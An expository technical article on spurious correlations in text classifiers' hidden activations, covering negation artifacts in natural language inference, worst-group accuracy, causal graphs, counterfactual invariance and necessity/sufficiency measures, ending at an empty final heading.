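# Spurious correlations between task-relevant and irrelevant features in the hidden activations of text classifiers

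## Text classifiers, hidden activations and correlated features

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam, or positive or negative for a review. It learns from labelled examples, and in practice it learns to use almost anything in them that predicts the label, including properties of the text that should not determine it. If a property tends to occur with a label but isn't what makes the label correct, the two are spuriously correlated.

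Contradiction detection is a much-studied case. The classifier has to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts another, the premise. To create the training data, crowd workers read a premise and write one hypothesis that follows from it, one that might be true and one that contradicts it. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that workers often use negation to write the contradictions. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". In MultiNLI, a large collection of such pairs, the word "no" occurs in 7.6% of the contradictions and "never" in 5.0%. In SNLI, the collection on which MultiNLI was modelled, every hypothesis containing "nobody is" is labelled a contradiction, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via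 LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Jaimes, 2025).

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled about 54% of MultiNLI's test pairs correctly, against 35% for always guessing the most common label. Contradiction is a relation between two sentences, so without spurious cues in the data, a classifier that sees only one of them should do little better than guess. Negation is only one of these cues, and vague words, purpose clauses and sentence length also help predict the label.

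A classifier that relies on negation words to detect contradiction can make mistakes when the two don't occur together. Take the invented premise "The shop is closed on Sundays". The hypothesis "The shop never opens on Sundays" follows from it, but the classifier will label the pair a contradiction because of the word "never". The hypothesis "The shop is busiest on Sundays" does contradict the premise, but the classifier may miss this because the hypothesis has no negation word.

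### The parts of a text classifier

A modern text classifier has two parts. The encoder is a large neural network that turns the text into a list of numbers, the activation vector. For the standard-size versions of BERT (Google, 2018) and its successor RoBERTa, the two encoders that recur most in this research, the list has 768 entries. These activations are "hidden" in the sense that they are neither the input nor the output. The second part is a linear last layer, which multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results. In the notation of Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, the encoder h maps a text x to a vector z = h(x). With two possible labels, the last layer then amounts to a single score:

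s = w · z + b = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b

The weights w and the constant b come from training. If s is above zero, the classifier predicts "contradiction", and otherwise "not a contradiction". With more than two labels, each label has its own weights, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest score. The encoder does all the complex processing of the text, since the last layer can only weight and add the values in z.

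Work on large language models often does not use a purpose-built classifier. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) takes internal activations at seven depths from two unmodified models (Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B), averages them over the words of the text and fits a linear score of the same form to the averages.

Each text can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per entry of z. A feature is a direction v in that space if v · z tends to be high for texts that have the feature and low for texts that lack it. One way to find v is to average the activations of texts with the feature and subtract the average for texts without it. Another is to train a linear classifier to separate the two sets and use its weights as v. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) describes the vectors from the second method under their usual name, concept activation vectors.

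A toy example with two axes shows why the direction of the last layer's weights matters. The first axis records whether the sentences contradict each other (+1 or −1), and the second records whether the hypothesis contains a negation word (+1 or −1). A positive score predicts a contradiction. With weights (1, 0), the last layer uses only the first axis and is always right. With weights (1, 2), a contradiction with a negation word sits at (1, 1) and scores 3, which is correct. A contradiction without one sits at (1, −1) and scores 1 − 2 = −1, which is wrong. A non-contradiction with a negation word sits at (−1, 1) and scores −1 + 2 = 1, which is also wrong. The encoder represents both features correctly under either set of weights, so the errors come entirely from the last layer.

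In real activations, the directions rarely line up with single entries of z, and they need not be perpendicular. Klein compared the directions for service and food in two language models' activations for restaurant reviews. The cosine of the angle between them was between 0.65 and 0.83, where 0 would mean perpendicular and 1 identical. Moving a review's activations along one of these directions therefore also moves them considerably along the other.

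A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, used to find out what the activations contain. A researcher freezes the encoder, runs labelled texts through it and trains the probe to predict some property of the texts, such as the presence of a negation word, from the stored activations. The probe's accuracy on new texts measures extractability, meaning how easily the property can be read from the activations. A probe has the same mathematical form as the classifier's last layer but plays no part in the classifier's predictions. High accuracy shows that something in the activations predicts the property, but in correlated data the probe may be using another feature that tends to accompany the property.

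### Correlation strength and the four groups

The main task is the prediction that the classifier is meant to make. A task feature is a property of the text, or its trace in the activations, that determines the correct label. A nuisance feature is a property that correlates with the label, but the classifier should not base its prediction on that property alone. In the running example, the task feature is the conflict in meaning between the two sentences, and the nuisance feature is the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the hypothesis.

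When both labels are binary, one number describes how tightly they go together. Kumar and colleagues define the correlation strength κ (kappa) as the share of examples in which the task label and the nuisance label agree. Here "agree" means that a contradiction has a negation word or a non-contradiction lacks one. Consider a thousand invented examples:

| | Negation word | No negation word |
|---|---|---|
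| Contradiction | 450 | 50 |
| Not a contradiction | 50 | 450 |

The labels agree in 450 + 450 = 900 cases, so κ = 0.9. They would be indistinguishable at κ = 1, and they are unrelated at κ = 0.5 if each label splits the data in half, as here. Without that balance, κ can be high even when the labels are uncorrelated. For example, if 90% of texts are non-contradictions and, independently, 90% lack a negation word, the labels agree 82% of the time. Experimenters therefore usually resample their data to balance the labels before they set κ. Klein writes ρ for the share of each task class that has the matching nuisance value, which equals κ when the task classes are the same size.

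The 900 examples that follow the pattern form the majority groups, and the 100 that break it form the minority groups. Suppose a classifier ignores meaning and answers "contradiction" exactly when the input contains a negation word. It gets all 900 majority examples right and all 100 minority examples wrong, so its average accuracy is 90%. The toy weights (1, 2) produce this result. A second classifier, which compares the meanings of the sentences but gets one in ten examples wrong in every group, also scores 90%. Average accuracy on a test set from the same source therefore doesn't distinguish the two. On a test set with κ = 0.5, the first classifier's accuracy drops to 50%, which is chance level, while the second's stays at 90%.

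The arithmetic behind this is a weighted average:

average accuracy = κ × (majority accuracy) + (1 − κ) × (minority accuracy)

At κ = 0.9, minority accuracy can fall from 90% to 50% while average accuracy falls by only four points. The usual remedy is to report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all combinations of task label and nuisance label. Pooling the two minority groups can hide low accuracy on one of them. A classifier that scores 95% on one and 5% on the other has a pooled accuracy of 50% and a worst-group accuracy of 5%.

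Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied this measure to BERT on MultiNLI, using six groups because they kept all three labels. Average test accuracy was 82.5% and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%, a serious gap but far from the total failure in the invented case. On the training data, the same model was at least 99.9% accurate even in its worst group, so it had fitted the rare examples without learning to handle new ones like them. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs combined entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise) with a negation word. Although this was the smallest group, standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with negation words, according to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020).

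Small groups also make the measure noisy. With 50 test examples and a true accuracy of 50%, chance moves the result by about seven points in either direction. Sagawa and colleagues re-split MultiNLI for this reason and put half of the data into the validation and test sets.

### The recurring datasets

MultiNLI contains 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*). Experiments on negation often merge "neutral" and "entailment" into one label, "not a contradiction", which gives the two-by-two table above.

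A second line of experiments on MultiNLI treats word overlap as the irrelevant feature. Hypotheses that reuse the premise's words tend to have the entailment label. The standard test is HANS, a set of premise-hypothesis pairs from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). In each pair, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, whether or not the hypothesis follows from it.

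In the third version, the irrelevant feature is artificial. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, edited MultiNLI so that a quarter of the examples have "!!" at the end of the hypothesis, and 90% of those are neutral.

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built the Bias in Bios dataset from 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations, and inferred each subject's gender from the pronouns. The task is to predict the occupation from the text after the first sentence, with gender as the nuisance feature. Klein uses a surgeon-versus-nurse version in which 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women, giving a κ of 0.88 if the two occupations are equally frequent.

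CEBaB starts from 2,299 restaurant reviews, which crowd workers rewrote to change one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise), for a total of 15,089 texts. Each text has a rating for every aspect and an overall score, so a researcher can treat service as the task and food as the nuisance, and check what happens when only the food changes.

### Three questions about a correlated feature

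In MultiNLI, labels correlate with word choice because a worker's decision to write a contradiction influences both. In Bias in Bios, the link between gender and occupation existed before anyone collected the data, so annotators' habits don't explain it.

A classifier may store a nuisance feature without using it. For example, a probe may find negation in the activations even if the last layer gives that direction no weight. Word counts in the training data do not show whether the classifier uses the feature either. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report that the odds of a contradiction label in MultiNLI are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present, but note that this alone does not show that BERT relies on the word. They also tested a stronger pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, which had an odds ratio of about 10. When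 they edited the pattern out of the text while preserving the meaning, neither BERT nor RoBERTa showed reliance on it.

If the directions for two features overlap, as those for food and service do in Klein's measurements, removing one also removes part of the other. Negation adds a difficulty that "!!" does not, because deleting a "not" often changes the correct label.

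## How a shared cause correlates two features

Two features of a text can be correlated without either influencing the other if a third variable influences both. Researchers describe such cases with causal graphs, which have a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The knob determines the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. Each of these relationships can be written as an equation, such as flame = gas level × igniter.

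An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves every other process unchanged. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match intervenes on the flame. The flame then no longer depends on the gas or the igniter, so the arrows into it disappear from the graph, while the arrow from the flame to the meat remains. The intervention changes how the meat cooks but doesn't turn the gas knob. By contrast, someone who only sees a high flame can infer that the gas is on.

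### A coin and two copies

Let C be a fair coin that comes up 0 or 1. A task feature T equals C with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. A nuisance feature N does the same, with errors independent of T's. The causal graph is T ← C → N, with no arrow between T and N.

T and N agree if both copy the coin correctly or both get it wrong, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. So κ is 0.82, and the four combinations have these shares:

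| | N = 1 | N = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 41% | 9% |
| T = 0 | 9% | 41% |

If N = 1, the probability that T = 1 is 82%, because N = 1 is evidence about the coin and the coin influences T. Once the coin's value is known, N adds no information about T. When C = 1, for example, T is 1 in 90% of cases, whatever the value of N. In the usual terminology, C "screens off" N from T.

Suppose someone sets N to 1 by hand in every case, which removes the arrow from C to N. T still copies the coin, so T is 1 in exactly half of the cases. A classifier that predicts T from N alone is right 82% of the time on the original data and 50% of the time after the intervention.

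The correlation between the two features is always weaker than each feature's correlation with their shared cause. If each feature independently matches the coin with probability q, the two features match each other with probability κ = q² + (1 − q)², so a κ of 0.9 requires a q of about 0.95.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example with a rarer cause. On 20% of days, a woman has a potassium deficiency, which makes her more likely to eat a banana and more likely to get a migraine. Each has a probability of 0.9 on those days and 0.1 on other days. She gets a migraine on about 65% of the days when she eats a banana and on 12% of the days when she doesn't. If she decides whether to eat one regardless of her usual habits, the probability of a migraine is 26% either way.

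### Words as effects of one cause

Joshi and colleagues apply this structure to text. In their graph, a common cause C produces all the words of the input. C could be the writer, a grammar or the sentence's meaning. Given C, the words are independent of one another, and any word may also have an arrow to the label Y. They acknowledge that real grammar makes words depend on one another more than this model allows.

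Under this graph, a word can be correlated with the label with or without having a causal effect on it. The paper's example of a correlation without a causal effect is the film title "Titanic" in sentiment classification. If a search engine tends to return positive reviews for famous films, a dataset built from its results will link the title to the positive label, but replacing "Titanic" with another title does not change the sentiment. The word "not" has a causal effect because it helps determine what the sentence means. The graph has an arrow from "not" to the label, and deleting the word from "not good" changes the correct label.

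Both processes can affect the same word. Negation changes the meaning of a hypothesis, and the crowd workers' habit of using it for contradictions adds to the correlation. A κ computed from the dataset combines both effects. Without the workers' habit, the correlation would shrink but, according to Joshi and colleagues, not disappear. They use probabilities of necessity and sufficiency to measure how much the label depends on a word.

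Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, use a different model, in which the nuisance has a label of its own. They divide the input x into task features and nuisance features, each of which determines its own label. The joint probability of labels and features is then

p(y_task | x_task) · p(y_nuisance | x_nuisance) · p(x_task, x_nuisance)

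The running example is photographs of cows and penguins. The animal's pixels determine the animal label, and the background's pixels determine the background label. The correlation is entirely in the third factor, since cows tend to stand on grass and penguins on snow. Given the task features, the nuisance features add no information about the task label.

The coin example fits this formula, with the table of four shares as the third factor. The formula does not specify why the features are correlated, and a shared cause is only one possible reason. "Titanic" also fits the formula, but the word "not" doesn't, because it would have to be both a task feature and a nuisance feature. A method that relies on this factorisation therefore makes an assumption that is false for negation.

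### Whether the text or the label came first

Joshi and colleagues treat the words as a cause of the label, but in many datasets the label came first. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) bases the causal direction on how people made the data. The text is the cause if one person produced it and another then labelled it, while the label is the cause if the writer produced a text to fit it.

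The direction of causation can differ within the same task. In intent classification, the label causes the text if writers declare their intent before writing, and the text causes the label if other people read the finished text and guess the intent. Jin and colleagues treat review sentiment as a cause of the text because the reviewer's opinion came before the review. Joshi and colleagues draw a causal arrow from the word "not" to sentiment, which suits a dataset in which annotators read finished reviews and label them. In MultiNLI, the label came first because workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label.

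Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, 2021) showed that the causal direction matters for training. Their goal is a classifier whose output stays the same when only the nuisance changes. For example, a sentiment classifier should treat "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food" alike. Formally, let X(n) be the text that would have existed if the nuisance N had been n, all else equal. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to N if f(X(n)) = f(X(n′)) for all values n and n′.

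Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each text, so nobody can check invariance directly. Veitch and colleagues instead looked for consequences of invariance that are visible in such data. An invariant classifier can use only the part of the text that N doesn't affect. The graph determines whether that part is correlated with N and what pattern the classifier's outputs must follow.

The graph has to specify whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text, and the source of the non-causal correlation between label and nuisance. One source is confounding, or a shared cause, as in the coin example. Veitch and colleagues imagine that book reviewers are more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and that book reviews also get more "helpful" votes. Positive sentiment and helpfulness are then correlated because both depend on the product.

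The other source of correlation is selection, the exclusion of some examples from the dataset. If a collector includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating will be correlated in the collected data. Selection can also produce the coin table. If we flip two independent fair coins many times, keep every pair that agrees and discard 78% of the pairs that disagree, the remaining pairs agree 82% of the time, even though the coins share no cause.

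### The condition that each graph implies

Veitch and colleagues proved that an invariant classifier must satisfy these conditions:

| Direction | Source of the correlation | What an invariant classifier's output must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | Confounding or selection | Independent of N among texts with the same label |
| Text causes label | Confounding only | Independent of N overall |
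| Text causes label | Selection only, and purely spurious | Independent of N among texts with the same label |

"Purely spurious" means that, given N and the unaffected part of the text, the rest of the text adds no information about the label. Joshi and colleagues equate this with the "Titanic" case.

The conditions follow from the paths in each graph. If the label causes the text, the unaffected part is connected to N only through the label. Holding the label fixed therefore breaks the connection, just as holding the coin fixed did.

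If the text causes the label and there is a shared cause U, the path is unaffected part → label ← U → N. Because two arrows meet at the label, this path creates a correlation between the unaffected part and N only when the label is held fixed. In an invented example, half of all reviews are well written, half are about books, and the two are independent. All the book reviews are positive and all the others are negative. A review is labeled "helpful" if it is well written or about a book. Among helpful reviews, every negative one is well written, because it isn't about a book and could not have got the label otherwise, but only half of the positive ones are. A classifier that looks only at the quality of the writing is invariant to sentiment and satisfies the overall condition, but it breaks the same-label condition.

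Selection also creates a path between the two features, on which two arrows meet at inclusion in the dataset. Because the data contains only included examples, inclusion is already fixed, and the path carries a correlation. This correlation disappears when the label is also held fixed.

Enforcing the wrong condition can therefore rule out a good classifier. Suppose that T in the coin table is the label and that the label causes the text. A classifier that is always right predicts 1 for 82% of the texts with N = 1 and for 18% of the texts with N = 0. It satisfies the same-label condition but not the overall condition, which requires predicting 1 equally often in both groups. A classifier that predicts 1 at the same rate r in both groups, with r between 18% and 82%, must err on at least 82% − r of the first group and r − 18% of the second. These error rates average 32%, so its accuracy can't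 exceed 68%.

Even the right condition can make a classifier discard useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is therefore more helpful. A classifier that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the added detail, although it would help predict helpfulness votes in any dataset.

### Training with the condition as a penalty

Veitch and colleagues turned the conditions into a penalty during training:

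training loss = ordinary classification loss + λ × penalty

The penalty uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between probability distributions that is zero if they are identical, to measure how much the classifier's outputs differ between texts with N = 0 and texts with N = 1. The marginal penalty compares all texts with N = 0 to all texts with N = 1, which enforces the overall condition. The conditional penalty makes the same comparison within each label and adds up the results. λ sets the penalty's weight.

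They tested both penalties on BERT classifiers. One artificial test used Amazon clothing reviews, and the label was whether the review gave four or five stars. The nuisance was a meaningless suffix on the words "the" and "and", such as "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". The suffix agreed with the label in only 30% of the training examples, so it predicted the opposite label. They then swapped the suffix in the test reviews and counted how often the predicted label changed. In this dataset the label causes the text, and the conditional penalty, which matches that causal structure, reduced the rate of changed predictions to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% at best for the marginal penalty. A strong marginal penalty also made the outputs more stable, but it greatly reduced accuracy.

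Two further tests used real sentiment as the nuisance. When the classifier predicted helpfulness votes, which readers cast after reading the text, the marginal penalty made it less sensitive to swapped positive and negative adjectives. When it predicted product category, which shapes what the reviewer writes, the conditional penalty reduced this sensitivity, while the marginal penalty raised it above the level with no penalty. In each test, the penalty that reduced sensitivity also gave the best accuracy when the correlation changed. Without a penalty, the helpfulness classifier's accuracy fell below chance when κ moved from 0.3 in training to 0.8 in testing. The penalised classifiers were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set, because they no longer relied on the correlation.

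On MultiNLI, with negation words as the nuisance, the conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and reduced average accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty did no better than ordinary training. A classifier needs words like "not" to detect contradictions properly, and the same-label condition allows it to use them, because a classifier that is always right satisfies the condition even if it uses negation words. The test therefore shows that the classifier handles rare groups better, not that it is invariant to negation.

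Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) proved in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no single independence condition is right for every graph, so a method with one built-in condition will fail on some datasets. In their test on images of toy objects, where the lighting depended on the type of object, the correct condition gave 85.4% accuracy and the best of three wrong ones gave 79.7%. All three wrong conditions still beat ordinary training, which uses no such condition and gave 65.5%. But accuracy with a wrong condition dropped below 40% as the weight of the penalty enforcing it increased.

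### Independence is weaker than invariance

A classifier can satisfy the right condition and still depend on the nuisance N, as Veitch and colleagues note. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example in which the output combines N with an independent fair coin: it is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The output is independent of N because it is 1 half of the time whatever N is, but changing N while keeping the coin fixed always changes the output.

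It has been proved that no set of independence conditions limits how often a two-valued output changes when the nuisance N does, and that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only functions exactly invariant to N are those that use nothing N influences. If N influences every part of the text, as a writer's mood might, only a constant prediction is exactly invariant in these models.

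A low MMD is therefore poor evidence of invariance. The 1.4% figure is better evidence because it comes from changing the nuisance and counting the predictions that changed, though it covers only the one change the experimenters made.

### Extending the graph to activations

An encoder computes its activations from the text, so the graph can also include the activations and the prediction. C influences T and N, both influence the text, the text determines the activations z, and z determines the prediction. Kumar and colleagues use this chain to define when part of the activations comes from a nuisance. An entry of z is causally derived from a concept if changing the concept's value, and the text along with it, changes that entry.

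In the coin example, suppose an encoder has two entries, z₁ = T and z₂ = N. Changing N changes only z₂, so only z₂ is causally derived from the nuisance. Yet a probe that sees only z₁ predicts N with 82% accuracy, because the coin influences both T and N. The definition separates activations that respond to the nuisance from activations that are only correlated with it.

The definition is harder to apply to real text because someone has to know how the text would differ if the concept were different. This is easy for "!!" at the end of a hypothesis, but Kumar and colleagues point out that for most sensitive or spurious concepts nobody knows the correct edit. If the concept is the writer's gender, a different gender might change the topic and tone as well as the pronouns. Negation causes another problem because deleting "not" can change the label. When it does, activations that track the contradiction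 also change and count as derived from negation, so removing everything derived from negation would remove part of the task feature.

Kumar and colleagues assume in their proofs that the activations divide cleanly into task entries and nuisance entries. Holstege and colleagues assume that their factorisation of the input also holds for the activations, with separate parts of the activations determining the two labels. They stress that this assumption may fail in practice, since training can mix the features or discard one of them.

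### Why the labels don't reveal the graph

The data in the coin table could have arisen in at least four ways. T and N may both copy a coin, N may copy T with probability 0.82, T may copy N with the same probability, or a collector may have thrown out most of the pairs that disagree. All four produce the same shares of 41%, 9%, 9% and 41%, so we cannot tell them apart by collecting more data on T and N. An intervention can rule some out. After someone sets N to 1, T will be 1 in 82% of cases if T copies N, and in 50% of cases under the other three explanations.

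Recording the suspected shared cause C is not enough to show that it causes both T and N. If T and N are correlated but become independent once C is fixed, the graph may be T ← C → N, but T → C → N and T ← C ← N imply the same pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, data on discrete variables can reveal only such patterns of dependence and independence without further assumptions about how the causes work. Kaur and colleagues found special conditions under which data from several environments identify the source of the correlation. In their more general graph, the data cannot identify the source, so someone has to specify it.

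The history of a text dataset can often explain part of why two features correlate. MultiNLI's instructions show that the label came before the hypothesis. The cause is harder to identify in Bias in Bios, because the biographies alone don't reveal why most of the surgeons in them are men. Another option is to edit the text, as CEBaB's crowd workers did. If the service rating stays the same when only the description of the food changes, the food's effect on the service rating did not cause the correlation between the two ratings in the original reviews.

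## Irrelevant features and features that are needed but not enough

Editing one feature of a text and checking whether the correct label changes can also help decide which features a classifier should ignore. The result depends on the feature. In a film review, the director's name may predict the rating, but swapping the name doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. In contradiction detection, a negation word predicts the label and also helps determine it. In an occupation classifier, gender predicts the occupation because men and women are unevenly distributed across real occupations.

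### Necessity and sufficiency

Joshi and colleagues sort features using two probabilities from the theory of causation. Both relate a feature, such as the presence of "not", to a label, such as "contradiction". The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that, in a text with both, replacing the feature with something else would make the label incorrect. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that, in a text with neither, adding the feature would make the label correct.

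PN(x, y) = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y )

PS(x, y) = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y )

Y(X = x) is the label the text would have if the feature were set to x, and Y(X ≠ x) is the label it would have if the feature took some other value that fits the context. Each probability is defined for a single text, and the feature's probability is the average over texts.

For "Titanic" and positive sentiment, both probabilities are about zero, since adding or replacing the title doesn't change what the reviewer thinks. Exceptions, such as a review that calls another film as good as "Titanic", are rare enough to ignore in the average.

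For "not" and contradiction, PN is high. Suppose the premise is "The shop is open on Sundays" and the hypothesis is "The shop is not open on Sundays". Replacing "not" with "also" removes the contradiction. To estimate PN, Joshi and colleagues masked the feature in a random sample of 20 examples, had a language model fill the gap with something else, and labelled the results themselves. They got 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for the artificial "!!". With 20 examples, the sampling error for negation is about 0.09 either way, which is far smaller than the 0.8 difference between negation and "!!".

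They judge the PS of "not" to be low but give no number, so here is a rough estimate. Adding "not" to a hypothesis that follows from the premise usually produces a contradiction, while a neutral hypothesis usually stays neutral. For example, if "The shop is busy on Sundays" is neutral, so is "The shop is not busy on Sundays". If half of the non-contradictions are entailments and half are neutral, PS is around 0.5, or lower if the "not" lands in an unimportant part of the sentence.

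Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS and group spurious features by their PN. Those with low PN, such as the director's name, are irrelevant, while those with high PN, such as negation, are needed but not enough. A good classifier should ignore the irrelevant features but has to use the needed ones together with the rest of the text.

They admit that the definition may be too strict. A feature has zero spuriousness only if it determines the label in every context, and hardly any feature of language does. Even "the movie is brilliant" doesn't indicate a positive review in "Only the director's mother thinks the movie is brilliant". In practice, they treat features with high PS as non-spurious, but they don't say how high PS must be.

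PN also depends on what replaces the feature. "The shop never opens" can be paraphrased as "The shop stays closed", which removes the negation word without changing the label. Ravuru and Srivastava use edits of this kind to test classifiers. Under such edits, the word is irrelevant and only the negative meaning is needed. Joshi and colleagues use random replacements, which change the word and the meaning together.

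### Counting every predictive word as an artifact

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a different criterion for spurious features. They start from the premise that a text's meaning comes from how its words combine, so any word can occur in a context that reverses its usual contribution. "Amazing" normally signals a good review, but not after "far from" or in a sarcastic remark. They add that a test of language understanding shouldn't be passable without combining the words, so no single word in such a test should make any label more likely than another. With two labels, P(y | word) should be 0.5 for every word. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems, and any word that violates it an artifact.

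This applies equally to a director's name, "not" and "she". If the word predicts the label, it is an artifact, whatever the reason.

Gardner and colleagues also model how artifacts arise. Suppose a worker draws examples from an unbiased distribution but discards a negative review containing "amazing" with probability r and thinks of another example. The share of positive labels among the examples with "amazing" is then 1/(2 − r). At r = 0.5 this is 67%, and collecting more data from the same workers doesn't lower it. More data only makes smaller deviations detectable, so even a slight habit produces a detectable artifact in a large enough dataset. Their significance test on SNLI corrects for 28,000 different words, so it flags a word only if its label share deviates by about five standard errors. With two balanced labels, the test would flag a word seen 100 times if one label accompanied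 it more than 75% of the time, and a word seen 10,000 times if the share exceeded 52.5%.

Classifiers pick up these slight correlations. Gardner and colleagues gave one-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. The words most strongly correlated with a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the least correlated words did. The researchers caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and that the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

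Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that the argument applies to combinations of words as well as single words. In their toy training set, the reviews "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced. A model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Context can reverse the meaning of a pair as well as a word, so by the same reasoning pairs need balancing too, and then triples. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the data contains nothing for a model to learn.

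They also dispute the aim, because much of what a text conveys is unstated and readers fill the gaps with defaults, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. Defaults are sometimes wrong, but a reader without them would understand less. Gardner and colleagues partly concede this, since they accept that "amazing" is a useful cue for someone who only wants to classify reviews accurately. Their condition is better read as a standard for test data than as a list of words that a classifier should ignore.

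### Words that predict nothing and still matter

Under counterfactual invariance, changing a feature does not change the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows that this condition neither implies nor is implied by the condition that no word predicts the label. The proof uses a small grammar for sentences such as "the pizza is great" and assumes that the food word alone determines the topic and that the verb and adjective alone determine the sentiment.

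Suppose that the reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 45% of the sentences praise pizza, 45% criticise sushi, 5% criticise pizza, and 5% praise sushi. The word "pizza" then predicts positive sentiment with 90% accuracy. The label is still invariant to this word, because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the sentiment of a sentence.

For the other direction, consider four equally common endings:

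| | "great" | "disappointing" |
|---|---|---|
| "is" | Positive | Negative |
| "isn't" | Negative | Positive |

Half of the sentences with "isn't" are positive, and so are half of those with "great", but swapping either word always reverses the sentiment. A search for individually predictive words would find none in this dataset, although the label depends entirely on those words.

Such a balance is also very unlikely, because people would have to call good pizza "not disappointing" as often as they call it "great". In ordinary text they don't, so almost every word that affects the label also predicts it. Eisenstein concludes that the correlations worth removing are those where a word predicts the label but a plausible causal model implies that changing the word wouldn't affect the label, which is true of "pizza" but not of "isn't".

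The weak point is that someone has to supply the causal model. Nobody can write a full one for a natural language, and Eisenstein argues that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task. But a partial model is often enough. For example, the sentiment of a film review clearly shouldn't depend on who the actors or director are.

Eisenstein raises a further problem, which also affects the sorting by PN and PS. Neither criterion separates "isn't" from "great", because both words are needed and neither is enough on its own. Researchers worry about a classifier that relies on negation but rarely about one that relies on adjectives, so they need another reason to treat the two differently. One reason Eisenstein suggests is that, across many tasks, each feature should directly inform only a few labels.

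### Gender in an occupation classifier

Changing "she" to "he" in a surgeon's biography doesn't change the correct label, so PN and PS are both zero. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal and Sharma, 2023) lists gender as an irrelevant feature for this task. But this edit changes only the words, and a person of a different gender might also have had a different career. Whether gender counts as irrelevant therefore depends on whether the analyst means changing the words or changing the person's gender.

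Gender also differs from the director's name because it will probably stay correlated with the label in new data. Suppose that surgeons and nurses are equally common in Bias in Bios and that a biography fits both equally well. Since men make up 85% of the surgeons and 9% of the nurses, a man then has a 90% chance of being a surgeon (0.85 / 0.94) and a woman has a 14% chance (0.15 / 1.06). Schwartz and Stanovsky defend using this kind of default, which here makes a classifier more accurate on average but leads it to overlook female surgeons. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the gaps between how often classifiers recognised men and women in an occupation followed the existing gender imbalance, and warned that using such classifiers could worsen it.

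The objection to using gender is therefore mainly a moral one. Veitch and colleagues note that when the nuisance is a protected attribute such as sex, counterfactual invariance is the same condition as counterfactual fairness, but they leave it to the analyst to decide which dependencies count as spurious. Researchers seldom settle the question by causal reasoning. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. Far more of them objected that a correlation wouldn't generalise (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), did harm (80) or was not one a human would use (53). Several of these reasons disagree about the three cases:

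| Reason to ignore a feature | Director's name | Negation word | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing it doesn't change the label | Applies | Doesn't apply | Applies if only the words change |
| It predicts the label by itself | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| The correlation won't hold in new data | Applies if reputations change | Applies to the part due to workers' habits | Doesn't apply while occupations stay unequal |
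| Using it does harm | Rarely applies | Rarely applies | Applies |

### How the choice of test changes the verdict

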